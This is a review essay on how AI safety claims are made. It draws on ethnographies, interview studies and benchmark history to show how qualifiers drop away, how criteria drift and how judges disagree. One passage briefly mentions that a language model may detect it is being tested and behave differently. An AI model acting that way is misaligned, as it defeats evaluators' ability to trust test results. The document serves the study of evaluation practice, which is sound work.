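# How safety claims are made in AI development: what ethnographic and interview studies show

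## What a safety claim is and how researchers study its making

A safety claim is a statement that the risk or harmful behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is below some level, offered as a reason to use or release the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make such claims when they release a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, which writes text in reply to a typed request, or prompt. Customers, regulators and journalists rely on these claims, usually without running their own tests. A small body of research examines how the people who produce the claims choose test questions, agree on what counts as a harmful answer, and word the results for outsiders.

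### Tests and the documents that report them

*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes the work behind a safety claim as a cycle. Developers first train a model to follow human preferences. People rank alternative answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers use its scores to train the first model further. They then look for prompts that still produce harmful answers, train the model again on those prompts, and repeat the search.

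Much of the testing uses a safety benchmark, a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule that measures unsafe behaviour in a model. Because the set is fixed, testers can compare scores across models. Red-teaming is a looser method in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly to find its faults. Spelda and Stritecky stress that it has no settled procedure, and that either people or other language models may write the hostile prompts. Testers often report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that a judge, which may also be a model, counts as having produced harmful output.

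Outsiders mostly read about the results in model cards and system cards. A model card is a short, standard description of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer report, often over a hundred pages, that a leading developer publishes with a new model. Much of either document consists of qualifiers, phrases that limit a claim by giving the test used, the conditions or the margin of error. Press releases and headlines have much less room for qualifiers.

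### Watching, asking and reading

Researchers study this work in three ways. In ethnography, the researcher spends a long time with a group of people, watching and often joining their work. In an interview study, the researcher asks people to describe their work, usually in about an hour, without watching them do it. In a document study, the researcher analyses what organisations and their critics have published.

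Observation can reveal details that a written report would leave out, as a case from ordinary software shows. In *Testing in the Wild*, Rooksby, Rouncefield and Sommerville observed testers on four projects, none of them safety-critical. At one small company, the programmers needed to know whether a server could send a message to many mobile devices at once. They guessed that their customer had about 1,000 users and began the test with 5,000 messages. They chose that number partly because it was well above the expected load and partly because it divided evenly among the five people testing. When the server handled the messages, someone joked that testing was finished, and they doubled the load. A written report could give the figure of 5,000 accurately, and a reader might still assume that it came from an engineering calculation.

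Interviewers can reach people in many organisations and ask for reasons that an observer may have to guess, but the accounts they get come after the event. Acceptance tests were supposed to take place at the same small company, with the customer relationship manager deciding on the outcome, and the observers thought this "little more than a formality". If they had only asked people to describe the company's procedure, they might have heard about the tests without learning how little they mattered.

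Grill (2024), in *Constructing Capabilities*, used public material, including news articles and social media posts, to examine how companies establish what their models can do. The study concerns capability claims rather than safety claims, but the handling of results is similar. When Google launched its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023, it reported a "general" capability as a single number, 90%, from a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Grill also describes how the makers of test sets often settle disagreements over the right answer by treating the majority view as the truth. Public documents allow comparison across companies and preserve the exact wording that the public saw, but they seldom include results that someone decided not to publish.

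Interview studies of AI development far outnumber observational ones, mainly because companies seldom let observers in. Observational studies were scarce even before language models. Rooksby and colleagues called ethnographies of software testing rare and found that most of them dealt with usability. Hansen and Luitse, who did fieldwork at the BBC and at a Dutch medical centre, wrote in *The Politics of Machine-Learning Evaluation* (2024) that research had still paid limited attention to the evaluation of AI.

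### How a statement loses its qualifiers

The best-known account of how uncertain results become accepted as facts comes from a biology laboratory. In the 1970s the French philosopher Bruno Latour spent two years at the Salk Institute in California with scientists who were isolating hormones from the brain. He and the British sociologist Steve Woolgar wrote up the study in *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979), which sorts the scientists' statements into five types, from open speculation to facts so familiar that nobody bothers to state them. The right-hand column below illustrates the types with invented examples from AI safety.

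| Type | Form of the statement | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conjecture, often at the end of a paper or in private talk | "Perhaps the training also works in languages we haven't tried." |
| 2 | Claim with a comment on how good the evidence is | "Early tests suggest that the model refuses most harmful requests." |
| 3 | Assertion with a source or date attached | "The developer reported in May that the model refuses harmful requests." |
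| 4 | Plain assertion, as in a textbook | "The model refuses harmful requests." |
| 5 | Unspoken assumption | A firm builds a product on the model and nobody raises the question. |

The ranking depends on the kind of qualifier rather than the number of qualifiers. Removing "the developer reported in May" from the third example produces the fourth, without any new test. Latour and Woolgar argue that scientists in the laboratory worked to get colleagues to drop the qualifiers and treat the assertion as established. To see whether colleagues did, Latour and Woolgar traced citations of one of the laboratory's papers, on a substance that inhibits growth hormone in rats. Between 1974 and 1977, it received 62 citations from 53 other papers. In 31 cases, the citing scientists seem simply to have used the conclusion as a fact in their introductions. Four papers confirmed it with new data, and one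 raised doubts about a measurement. The conclusion may well have deserved this reception, but it became established far more through reuse than through retesting.

A statement can also move back towards conjecture, as when a referee in the laboratory's files called one conclusion "premature". But Latour and Woolgar acknowledge that a qualifier does not always weaken a statement. A reference reminds readers that fallible people produced the result, but it can also support what would otherwise be a bare assertion. Adding "according to outside testers" to a claim about an AI model could weaken or strengthen it, depending on who the testers are and what readers think of them.

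### Whether the test resembles use

*Laboratory Life* hardly covers a problem specific to technology, which is that people test a thing in one place in order to rely on it in another. In 1993 the sociologist Trevor Pinch argued that using a test result as a forecast involves a projection from the test to conditions of use, which depends on a judgement that the two are alike in the respects that matter. The result itself cannot show whether they are alike. Researchers now use the term external validity for the degree to which a test result holds for other users, places and times.

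Marres and Stark (2020), in *Put to the Test*, discuss Pinch's work alongside Donald MacKenzie's study of American ballistic missiles, which the military tested by firing them from California towards the Marshall Islands. MacKenzie argued that any such test can be challenged, and he sought to explain why most results are accepted without a challenge. His explanation was that accredited practitioners share a convention about what counts as adequate testing. Marres and Stark find this dated because sociologists can no longer take public trust in experts for granted, and because many tests now take place within social life and change it. Their description fits language models fairly well, since developers keep testing the models and collecting users' preferences after release.

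Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, describes a case where the resemblance failed. In the 1990s a German company altered a common soil bacterium so that it would turn plant waste into alcohol. When researchers in Oregon added the leftover sludge, which contained live bacteria, to soil where wheat was growing, the wheat died within two weeks. The initial tests for the US Environmental Protection Agency had used sterile soil, which lacks the organisms the bacterium interacted with. People dispute how close this came to disaster, and the lead researcher withdrew her statement that the agency had formally approved field trials. Downer's general argument, which doesn't depend on that dispute, is that potentially endless factors might matter to a test and testers can control only so many, so they can never be sure they have included the right ones.

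AI evaluators have their own terms for this. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) defines a proxy scenario as a test situation that stands in for the real one under safer or more convenient conditions, and a reality gap as the difference between a model's performance in optimised tests and the outcomes with real people. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) hypothesises that unrealistic test scenarios partly explain AI's disappointing performance in the field. Unlike a missile or a bacterium, a language model may also pick up cues that it is being tested and act on them, which would weaken any inference from how it behaves in tests to how it behaves in use. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute collected real tasks from their colleagues' use of a coding assistant, so that they could tell whether such cues came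 from the task or from the artificial surroundings.

### From 490 refusals to "safe against misuse"

In an invented example, a developer sends a model 500 harmful prompts in English, once each, and an automated judge counts 490 refusals. The developer announces that the model "refuses 98% of harmful requests", and on a sales page this later becomes "safe against misuse".

The percentage is correct, but without the number 500, readers can't work out the margin of error. For 490 out of 500, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 96.4% to 98.9%. That range assumes the prompts are a random sample of all the harmful requests the model will ever receive. They aren't, because somebody wrote or chose them. The change from "these 500 prompts" to "harmful requests" matters more than the missing margin of error. A benchmark score describes performance on one set of data, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology*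 (2025) argues that any wider conclusion needs further assumptions. The announcement also omits the language, the single attempt per prompt and the automated judge.

"Safe against misuse" drops the 2%, the only sign that the model ever failed. If each new attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a user who made 50 attempts would have about a 64% chance of getting a harmful answer. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is only illustrative, but a score from single attempts doesn't measure the risk from repeated ones. The phrase also replaces refusal, which the test measured, with safety. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Someone might split a dangerous project into questions that each look innocent, and the model could answer them all without lowering its refusal score. The phrase also names no level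 of risk, so it is hard to say what result would contradict it.

Each of these losses suggests something to ask about a real claim.

1. What did the testers sample? Suppose the 500 prompts covered ten subjects, with fifty prompts on each, and all ten failures concerned the same subject. The model would then have refused only 80% of the requests on that subject, behind an average of 98%.
2. Who judged the answers? If people reread the 490 refusals and found 15 that began with an apology and then gave the harmful information anyway, the refusal rate would fall to 95% and the attack success rate would rise from 2% to 5%. Those readers might disagree among themselves too. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different people give the same item the same label.
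3. What did the developer leave out? This covers conditions that nobody tested, such as other languages or long conversations, and also results that somebody obtained and did not publish.
4. Who decided that it was enough? No score contains its own pass mark. In one case that Hansen and Luitse cite, a news recommender was accurate enough, and editors still kept it off their sites because they wanted to protect the public interest. A manager with a release date might lean the other way.
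5. Who could check? A first-party researcher is an employee of the company, a second-party researcher is a collaborator or contractor bound by its confidentiality terms, and a third-party researcher is a fully independent outsider. Some independent evaluators now carry out embedded assessments, for which they get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

### Why the history of a claim does not refute it

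The claim could still be true even if all five questions had bad answers. The invented model might refuse nearly every harmful request it receives, in which case its developer would have been right despite having weak evidence. Careful testers can also be wrong if they overlook something like the organisms in the soil.

Critics have long suspected sociologists of science of denying this. *Latour's Prosaic Science*, an essay written about a decade after *Laboratory Life*, counts Latour among the "anti-realists" who think that people make facts rather than find them. Latour rejected the charge in *Do You Believe in Reality*, replying that science studies had "added reality to science" by showing researchers at work with their instruments. *Laboratory Life* gives some support to both readings, but it does apply its argument to itself, concluding that its own account is also open to qualification.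 Researchers can use the method without settling this dispute. If every test is open to challenge, as MacKenzie held, then the possibility of a challenge cannot separate poor tests from good ones. Telling them apart requires looking at the particular weakness and, where possible, running the test again with new prompts or a different judge.

Spelda and Stritecky draw the stronger conclusion that claims about the safety of language models are accepted more because of the risk management routines around the tests than because of what the tests can show. They borrow an argument from software engineering. Even a simple program has more possible paths through it than anyone can test, so an estimate of its overall reliability depends on assumptions about errors on the untested paths. Likewise, no limited sample of a model's answers can guarantee all its future answers. The argument is convincing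 against guarantees, but less convincing against a developer who states that harmful answers stayed below 4% on a described set of prompts, under described conditions, and who lets outsiders repeat the test.

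## Two development teams observed from the inside

In two ethnographies, a researcher joined a development team and watched its members decide whether a result was good enough. The first studied a corporate data science team in 2017, before companies built products on large language models, and the second studied a university team building a teaching chatbot in 2025. Neither ethnographer observed the safety team of a frontier laboratory (a company that develops the most capable models). Their accounts are still relevant to safety claims because they record what a published score leaves out, such as who chose the measure and what persuaded people to accept the result.

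### A corporate data science team in 2017

*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) reports on fieldwork at a company the researchers call DeepNetwork. It was a multi-billion-dollar American e-commerce and media business that owned more than a hundred smaller companies. Passi worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017, after going through the company's technical interviews. Passi joined a team of eight to eleven people and was leading two projects after about two months. The article describes other projects, on which colleagues did the main work. The researchers conducted more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of field notes. The company could decide which data they collected, but the researchers kept control of the analysis.

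Passi and Jackson group their observations under four tensions. Colleagues disagreed about what a performance number meant. They trusted results that matched their intuition, but they also wanted to learn things from data science that their intuition had missed. They doubted data from sources of uneven quality. They also had to decide whether to rely on models whose individual decisions nobody could explain.

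Numbers and intuition caused most of the trouble in a project to predict which customers of one subsidiary would cancel their subscriptions. The data scientists had built two models. About 30% of the customers the better model flagged as likely to cancel did so, compared with about 20% for the other model. (The team called this accuracy, though statisticians would call it precision.) The director of data science was "disappointed" in both. A business analyst who had hoped for 80% or 90% said later that his expectations had been "shattered".

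The figure did not improve, but the team's disappointment faded. Its members argued that cancellations were extremely hard to predict, since a customer might leave to save money or because a boss said so, and that a few correct predictions were better than none. They also replaced each customer's label, likely to cancel or not, with a probability, and listed the customers in order of risk. Explaining the ranked list to colleagues, the director said, "By doing this we deemphasize the 30%."

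A ranked list does help staff with little time, because they can call the customers at the top first. But whether 30% was a useful result depended on how many customers cancelled overall. If 5% of all customers cancelled, a list on which 30% did so would be six times better than names picked at random, but if 25% cancelled, it would be barely better. Passi and Jackson do not give the overall rate, and by their account the team compared 30% with zero.

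The team settled the matter for the time being at a meeting in June 2017 with two business analysts from the subsidiary. Within minutes, both analysts called the results "useful". The accuracy figure came up once in the hour, and nobody looked at individual customer accounts. The analysts were impressed instead by a list of the factors that had weighed most in the models' predictions, such as how much a customer used the service. When the director asked whether the list matched their intuition, one of them replied, "Definitely! These are things we already focus on."

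The other analyst asked why a factor that the company considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager answered that the company might already be acting on it, in which case it would no longer separate the customers who left from those who stayed. He may have been right, but if staff treat familiar factors as support for a model and unfamiliar ones as discoveries, the list can hardly count against the model. DeepNetwork's staff did not always reason this way. In another project, business staff rejected a model because its results matched everything they already knew. The analysts at the June meeting also agreed to a pilot, which could show whether fewer customers left. Passi and Jackson do not report how the pilot turned out.

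The other two tensions, over data and opaque models, came up at a subsidiary that sold lenders and car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans. The company wanted to predict which applicants lenders would accept. It had credit information for only about 100,000 of roughly a million people, and the information came as ranges that differed between suppliers. Business analysts told the data scientist that 500 was the score that mattered, so he tried to predict whether each person was above or below it. Many people were in the range from 476 to 525, and every way he tried to handle them made the model less accurate. He finally deleted them all and reached 76% accuracy.

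He admitted that this was an imperfect solution. The 76% applied to a set of people from which he had removed the hardest cases, but the company's future applicants would still include such cases. A safety team could raise a refusal score in the same way, by dropping prompts that are hard to classify as harmful or harmless. The business team rejected the model and would not agree even to a pilot. However, Passi and Jackson record complaints only about the low score and the lack of an explanation of how the model worked, and none about the deletion.

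Over the six months, Passi and Jackson saw several cases in which staff questioned a number they thought too low, for instance by splitting it into different kinds of error, while they often passed on satisfactory numbers without questioning them. This complicates the account in *Laboratory Life*, in which scientists wanted colleagues to drop the qualifiers from their claims. At DeepNetwork, people added qualifiers to defend weak results. The qualifiers could well be true, since some predictions are harder than others and some errors matter less. But staff who question only the low numbers will tend to correct errors in only one direction.

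### A university team building a teaching chatbot

The second team worked with language models. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks, from June to August 2025, in which three developers at a private American university were building InstructAI, a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. They worked with the university's teaching centre, whose consultants give such advice in person, and a scholar at the centre set the requirements. Szymanski joined the team, observed its work for 70.8 hours, read its messages and documents, and interviewed the developers and some of the teaching experts towards the end. Szymanski offered opinions but tried to stay out of final decisions.

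The developers first tried to define good output by example, using "gold standard" conversations between lecturers and consultants both to train the model and to compare with its answers. They planned to record real consultations but learned that recording might change the conversations and put lecturers off. They then staged a few consultations with four participants, but these produced too little material, and the transcripts needed heavy editing. Finally, they built a simulator, a chatbot that played a lecturer with a problem, and paid 18 experts to type their advice to it. This produced more than 130 dialogues, though each expert could do only two or three at a time before the problems began to repeat.

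Even 130 dialogues were too few for training, so the team generated synthetic ones in the same style and ended up with 1,000. Nobody had time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly, so the developers assessed only the answers of the model trained on them. They could truthfully have described InstructAI as trained on conversations modelled on expert advice, but a listener might have assumed that an expert had at least looked at the conversations.

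They also tried to define good output with rules. They planned to have a second language model score the chatbot's answers against written criteria. The developers drafted the criteria from online guides to good teaching advice but found the result too generic. One guessed that the draft was a six out of ten and that experts could raise it to a nine. The team therefore held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, who edited the draft, compared the chatbot's answers with the second model's scores, and then tried the chatbot themselves.

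Where the experts disagreed with the judge, they clarified the wording, adjusted the scales or added context. They could not rerun the judge during the session to see whether new wording changed its scores, so the edits stayed small. Some experts also struggled to assess the criteria, as the developers had asked, because they kept thinking about what they wanted from the chatbot.

The developers then asked experts to score the chatbot's answers. The experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating with a reason. This soon proved too tedious, so the developers took over the scoring, reasoning that after the workshops they had a fair sense of how an expert would apply the criteria. They also used the judge to compare InstructAI with a standard GPT model, and reworded the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to those the experts and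 developers had made by hand. The technical lead complained that the scores could change whenever someone added to the instructions, and called the judge "kind of a black box".

In practice, the developers' judgement prevailed. The experts had most influence over the wording of the criteria, but the developers decided what the wording meant in particular cases and which criteria mattered. The developers may have been good stand-ins for the experts. They could have checked this by measuring inter-rater reliability between themselves and a few experts, but Szymanski and colleagues report no such figure. Agreement between the judge and the developers could not show it either, because the developers had adjusted the judge partly to match their own ratings.

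The technical lead also said that if most of the scores on a criterion were perfect, "maybe that criterion is not important", and the team would try another. This makes sense when choosing between two models, since a criterion that both always meet cannot separate them, but less sense when judging whether a model is safe to use. Suppose both models always met a criterion requiring the chatbot to keep a lecturer's personal troubles confidential. The team might drop the criterion, and would then have no score for detecting whether a later version began to fail.

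One of the experts expected to recommend the finished tool to lecturers, and said that knowing the designers would give the recommendation "a lot of credibility". A lecturer who heard that teaching experts had helped to set the standards would probably assume that they had also scored the answers, so the claim could grow stronger without anyone saying anything false. Szymanski's observation ended before the university released the chatbot, so there is no record of what lecturers heard.

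### Criteria that change once people see the answers

The experts in the workshops revised criteria that someone else had drafted. People also revise their own, which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They gave nine industry practitioners a tool for writing automatic checks on a model's output, and a task in which the model had to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Two participants began with the rule that everything the model picked out must be a proper noun. After reading several answers that broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. An answer with five names and one ordinary noun would fail under the first rule and pass under the second, with no change to the model.

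Five of the nine participants reinterpreted a criterion in this way and also wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad answer. One participant twice marked an answer as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Another said of a rule about hashtags, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine the criteria before judging some answers. Their evidence comes from sessions of about an hour on a task that was new to the participants, and people who know a task well might change their minds less.

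A more structured study suggests that experienced professionals, too, revise their criteria after seeing answers. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten people who had used such professionals' services, and five language models to write criteria for answers to requests about diet or algebra. Each wrote a first set after reading only the request, then read three answers and revised the set. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand; afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2.

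Some of the new criteria corrected faults in the answers. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after reading an answer that had recommended it. Other criteria described what an answer already did. After reading an answer that began by calling a food a poor choice, a dietitian required every answer to give its verdict "right away". Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are drift or overfitting, meaning that people fit their standards too closely to the examples in front of them. The language models were more prone to overfitting than the human participants. They based new criteria on what the answers contained and added none about what was missing or wrong. No group revised its criteria without reading answers, so the study can't show how much of the change came from the answers and how much from thinking again.

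Testers need to be able to revise their rules, because some turn out to be badly worded. The problem arises when a team revises its criteria while reading a set of answers and then reports the score on the same set. Imagine testers who start with the rule that a model must give no information useful for making a weapon. After reading many partly helpful answers, they settle on the rule that it must give no complete instructions. A reader told that the model passed 97% of the tests could not tell which rule they had applied. To avoid this, the team could settle on the wording first and then score answers that nobody had read while discussing it. It could also publish the earlier versions of the rule.

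### Scores that do not tell a team what to do

Two teams are too few to show how common any of this is. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, draws on interviews with 19 practitioners, held between February and May 2025 and lasting 45 to 60 minutes each. They worked at organisations ranging from fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies, on products for hospitals, law firms, schools and car makers, among others. Nearly all built on models that other companies had trained. They described ten kinds of activity. Four were evaluation itself, and the other six were designing evaluations and the office work around them, such as getting colleagues to agree on a measure.

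| Type of evaluation | Participants (of 19) | What it involved | A limit that participants described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 | Trying the product out and judging by impression | Most could not say exactly what they did |
| User feedback | 17 | Thumbs up or down, star ratings, watching people use the product | A thumbs-down does not show what went wrong |
| Expert evaluation | 15 | Regular review by lawyers, designers and other specialists | Specialists are expensive to recruit |
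| Automated tests | 13 | Standard metrics, public leaderboards, judge models | One participant found benchmarks "bordering on useless" for the product |

Only three of the participants were using a language model as judge, so the university team was unusual in doing so, though its reliance on experts was common.

Participants often chose a measure because colleagues would accept it. One, who worked on content moderation, reported an F1 score because it was a single number that could satisfy people who did not know what it meant. The score combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the system flags:

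F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A filter with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 score of about 0.64, and so does a filter with the two figures swapped. The first filter misses half of the harmful posts, while the second misses only a tenth, but half of the posts it flags are innocent. The F1 score doesn't reflect this difference, and which filter is safer depends on the use.

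Even with an agreed measure, 17 of the 19 participants had trouble turning results into improvements, which is the gap in the study's title. Sometimes the result was too vague. One team tested a chatbot with a young Black woman who found it patronising. The developers believed her, but they could not tell from her reaction whether to change the tone, the length of the answers or the chatbot's persona. In other cases the result was specific but the cause was unclear. A chatbot that answers questions from a company's documents has to search for relevant passages, rank them and pass them to the model along with written instructions. A bad answer may come from any of these steps or a combination of them. One participant with a score of 4.6 out of ten did not know where to start.

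A different participant described a team that had agreed to measure "groundedness", meaning how far an answer rests on the documents the customer supplied. They chose it because it was the measure that colleagues "were rejecting the least". When the participant asked whether a bad score would make them withdraw the product, nobody answered. Van der Maden and colleagues treat this as part of the same gap, but it seems to be a separate problem. A team that cannot find the cause of a low score can still decide not to release the product. This team had no pass mark, and finding the cause of a low score would not have given it one. For a safety claim, the missing pass mark is probably more serious, because a team that never says which score would stop a release can present any score as acceptable.

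Some teams knew about a fault and released the product anyway. One participant said that when findings arrived late, the usual response was "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." The same participant described a better arrangement, in which the team first listed the outcomes it wanted to avoid, turned them into requirements, and tied every test to a requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product had not met. Van der Maden and colleagues also advise teams to change one thing at a time and measure the effect. That should help when a single component is at fault, but it may miss faults that some participants described, which appear only when several components interact.

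The study's most debatable argument is that vibe checks may be a necessary adaptation, because language models are unpredictable and people legitimately disagree about what makes a good answer. Earlier researchers treated heavy manual testing as a weakness that better metrics would fix. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which teams spent 76.6% of their evaluation effort on manual testing, so the habit is not confined to small firms. But a practice can be common without being necessary, and people may also rely on impressions because they are short of time. Impressions are good for finding faults that nobody thought to measure, but they are a poor basis for a public safety claim because an outsider can't repeat them.

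Like other interview studies, this one relies on people's own accounts. Van der Maden and colleagues also recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, and say this may have favoured people interested in evaluation. The figure of 17 out of 19 shows the difficulty is widespread in a varied group, but it is not an estimate for the industry.

### What carries over to frontier laboratories

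Some of these findings follow from the nature of the work, so they probably apply to a frontier laboratory's safety team as well. Anyone who scores open-ended answers needs a written rule and has to read some answers to find out whether the rule works. Expert time is expensive everywhere, so there will always be a reason to hand the scoring to developers or to a judge model. Criteria probably shift at times in a laboratory too, and its staff probably look harder for errors in bad results than in good ones. The studies in this section can't show how often these things happen there or how much they change the published figures.

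Other findings depend on the setting. Most participants in the interview study could not retrain the models they used, but a laboratory can, so it has more ways to act on a bad result. It can also hire more experts and may set its thresholds before testing begins. Whose judgement prevails could differ too. At DeepNetwork, the business team that would have had to use the loan model could refuse a trial. A safety team may or may not have such power over a release. The audience also differs. In both ethnographies, the people who had to accept the results worked for the same organisation as the developers, and neither ethnographer followed a result to customers, regulators or the press.

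The largest difference may be how soon an error is found. DeepNetwork's director was willing to trust a model he could not explain because he expected to find out in a pilot if it failed, and he said he would then call it a failure. A company can find out within months whether its calls to customers reduce cancellations. Serious misuse of a language model is rare and often hidden, so a few months without reported misuse after a release are weak evidence that the safety claim was right. To let outsiders check its claims sooner, a laboratory could keep dated copies of its scoring rules, a list of the test items it deleted, and a record of the pass mark it chose before seeing any results.

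## How developers of safety benchmarks describe their work

When a laboratory writes its own safety tests, outsiders have to trust its records. A public benchmark should reduce that dependence, because anyone can read the prompts and run them on several models. Developers of these benchmarks know a lot about their weaknesses, but researchers have seldom asked them. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers about what they hoped their benchmarks would do, what became of the benchmarks, and how they kept them up to date.

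### Five developers and their unknown users

The interviews took place by video between November 2025 and January 2026 and lasted about an hour each. Four participants worked in industry and one at a university. Between them they had worked on tests of mental health advice, bias, toxicity, human well-being and the handling of differing values, and one had specialised in evaluation methods for more than ten years. They wanted benchmarks to measure progress and allow comparisons across the industry. One also wanted to use benchmarks to hold companies accountable to a standard the companies had not shaped.

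The developers rarely learned how their benchmarks were used. One had posted a benchmark for bias and toxicity on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but he said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used." Even the two participants who had tailored or piloted their benchmarks with clients lacked feedback from the wider field.

When interviewers asked which benchmarks their teams regularly used, the industry participants said they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. They relied instead on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, and they changed these evaluations continually. One participant doubted that a good or bad score had any consequence beyond letting a company say "oh, my product is okay", and thought companies often promoted benchmarks for publicity.

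Li and colleagues interviewed five developers, which is enough to show that some work this way, but not how many do. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. If the five had been a random sample of all developers of safety benchmarks, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 72%, at the 95% confidence level. Li and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and social media, so the uncertainty is even greater. They also relied on what participants told them, and a participant might not use public benchmarks while a colleague runs several for the company's next release document.

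### What users do with a score

In a larger study, *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against them. They worked in research, product development and policy, and most did not specialise in safety. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as evidence that a model was good enough. One engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but of little use for telling which of two people is healthier.

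Low scores influenced decisions more than high scores, which seldom secured approval. A sudden drop could prompt developers to look for a bug, and one research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Accounts of release decisions differed. A software developer had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark, while a research scientist who built benchmarks for safety features recalled late nights replacing a version of a model after disappointing results.

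It makes sense to give low scores more weight than high ones when judging safety. A single answer explaining how to make a poison reveals a fault, while a test that finds no faults covers only the prompts it included.

The same research scientist avoided public safety benchmarks because his company defined safety through its own policy. A public test might fail an answer that the company allowed, or pass one that it prohibited. This probably explains some of what Li and colleagues heard a year later. A company can have good reasons to prefer its own tests, even if outsiders then cannot check them.

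### A method built for contests

*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces the preference for comparison to the early 1960s, when several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting and each tested its method on its own samples. Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, which gave them 1,800 characters on punch cards. One published method that had reached 78.4% accuracy in its inventors' tests reached only 19.6% on the new characters.

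Highleyman mailed copies of the data to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping. He called it an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard", but other researchers adopted it. Orr and Kang see this as typical. In their view, a dataset becomes a benchmark because it is available and others have used it, and people then forget how casually somebody put it together.

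In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA, which had lost faith in AI researchers' promises, began tying its funding to shared tasks and numerical scores. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests as a neutral party. This let officials follow progress without relying on the researchers' own claims. Some laboratories took part without DARPA funding.

The Netflix Prize made benchmarking a public competition in 2006. Netflix offered a million dollars for a system that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. The winning team achieved this in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the result because its engineers judged that the gain did not justify the work. By then the company was also moving from posting DVDs to streaming, so it could see what people watched and cared less about how they rated it.

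A contest can show which entrant did best on a task, but not whether the task still matters. Choosing the wrong task for film recommendations costs money, but if a company cites its first place on a safety benchmark as a reason to release a model, the public bears part of the risk that the benchmark tests the wrong thing.

### Error or honest disagreement

Highleyman knew which letter each person had been asked to write. The developer of a safety benchmark usually has no such answer key and must get people to judge which prompts or answers are harmful. To measure inter-rater reliability, developers often have two people label the same items and calculate Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

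kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two raters agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 85% of answers, and each calls about 82% of them safe. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would say "safe" about 67% of the time and both would say "harmful" about 3%, so they would agree on roughly 70% of answers. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or 0.5. If each rater had called half of the answers safe, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.7. A developer who reports kappa should therefore also report the raw agreement and how many items each rater called harmful.

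Automated judges disagree too. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that look up documents before answering, some pairs of judges reached a kappa of only 0.47 or 0.48, but their average scores over many answers showed broadly the same trends. Changing the judge may therefore change the percentages without changing how the models compare.

The developers Li and colleagues interviewed interpreted low agreement among annotators in two ways. Some treated it as an error to remove. The evaluation specialist said that reliability was necessary but not sufficient for validity, and wanted the field to put more effort into reliability. The university developer found that even clinicians struggled to agree on what was harmful in mental health, so he held training sessions with group discussions, followed by several rounds of labelling. Others saw low agreement as real disagreement about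 harm. One pointed out that stereotypes differ across the world, and wanted benchmarks to cover the range of views instead of settling on one.

Group discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also persuade a hesitant rater to go along with a confident one. Agreement rises in both cases, so the claim "clinicians agreed on the labels" is weaker than it sounds if they agreed only after several meetings.

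A study of psychiatrists shows how hard it can be to tell error from disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers about mental health on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers conventionally call values below 0.40 poor.

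The raters agreed least on whether the chatbot had made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 and reserved high marks for answers that explicitly reminded the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied with answers that suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. Jafari and colleagues interviewed the raters and concluded that they disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, not simply because they had made mistakes.

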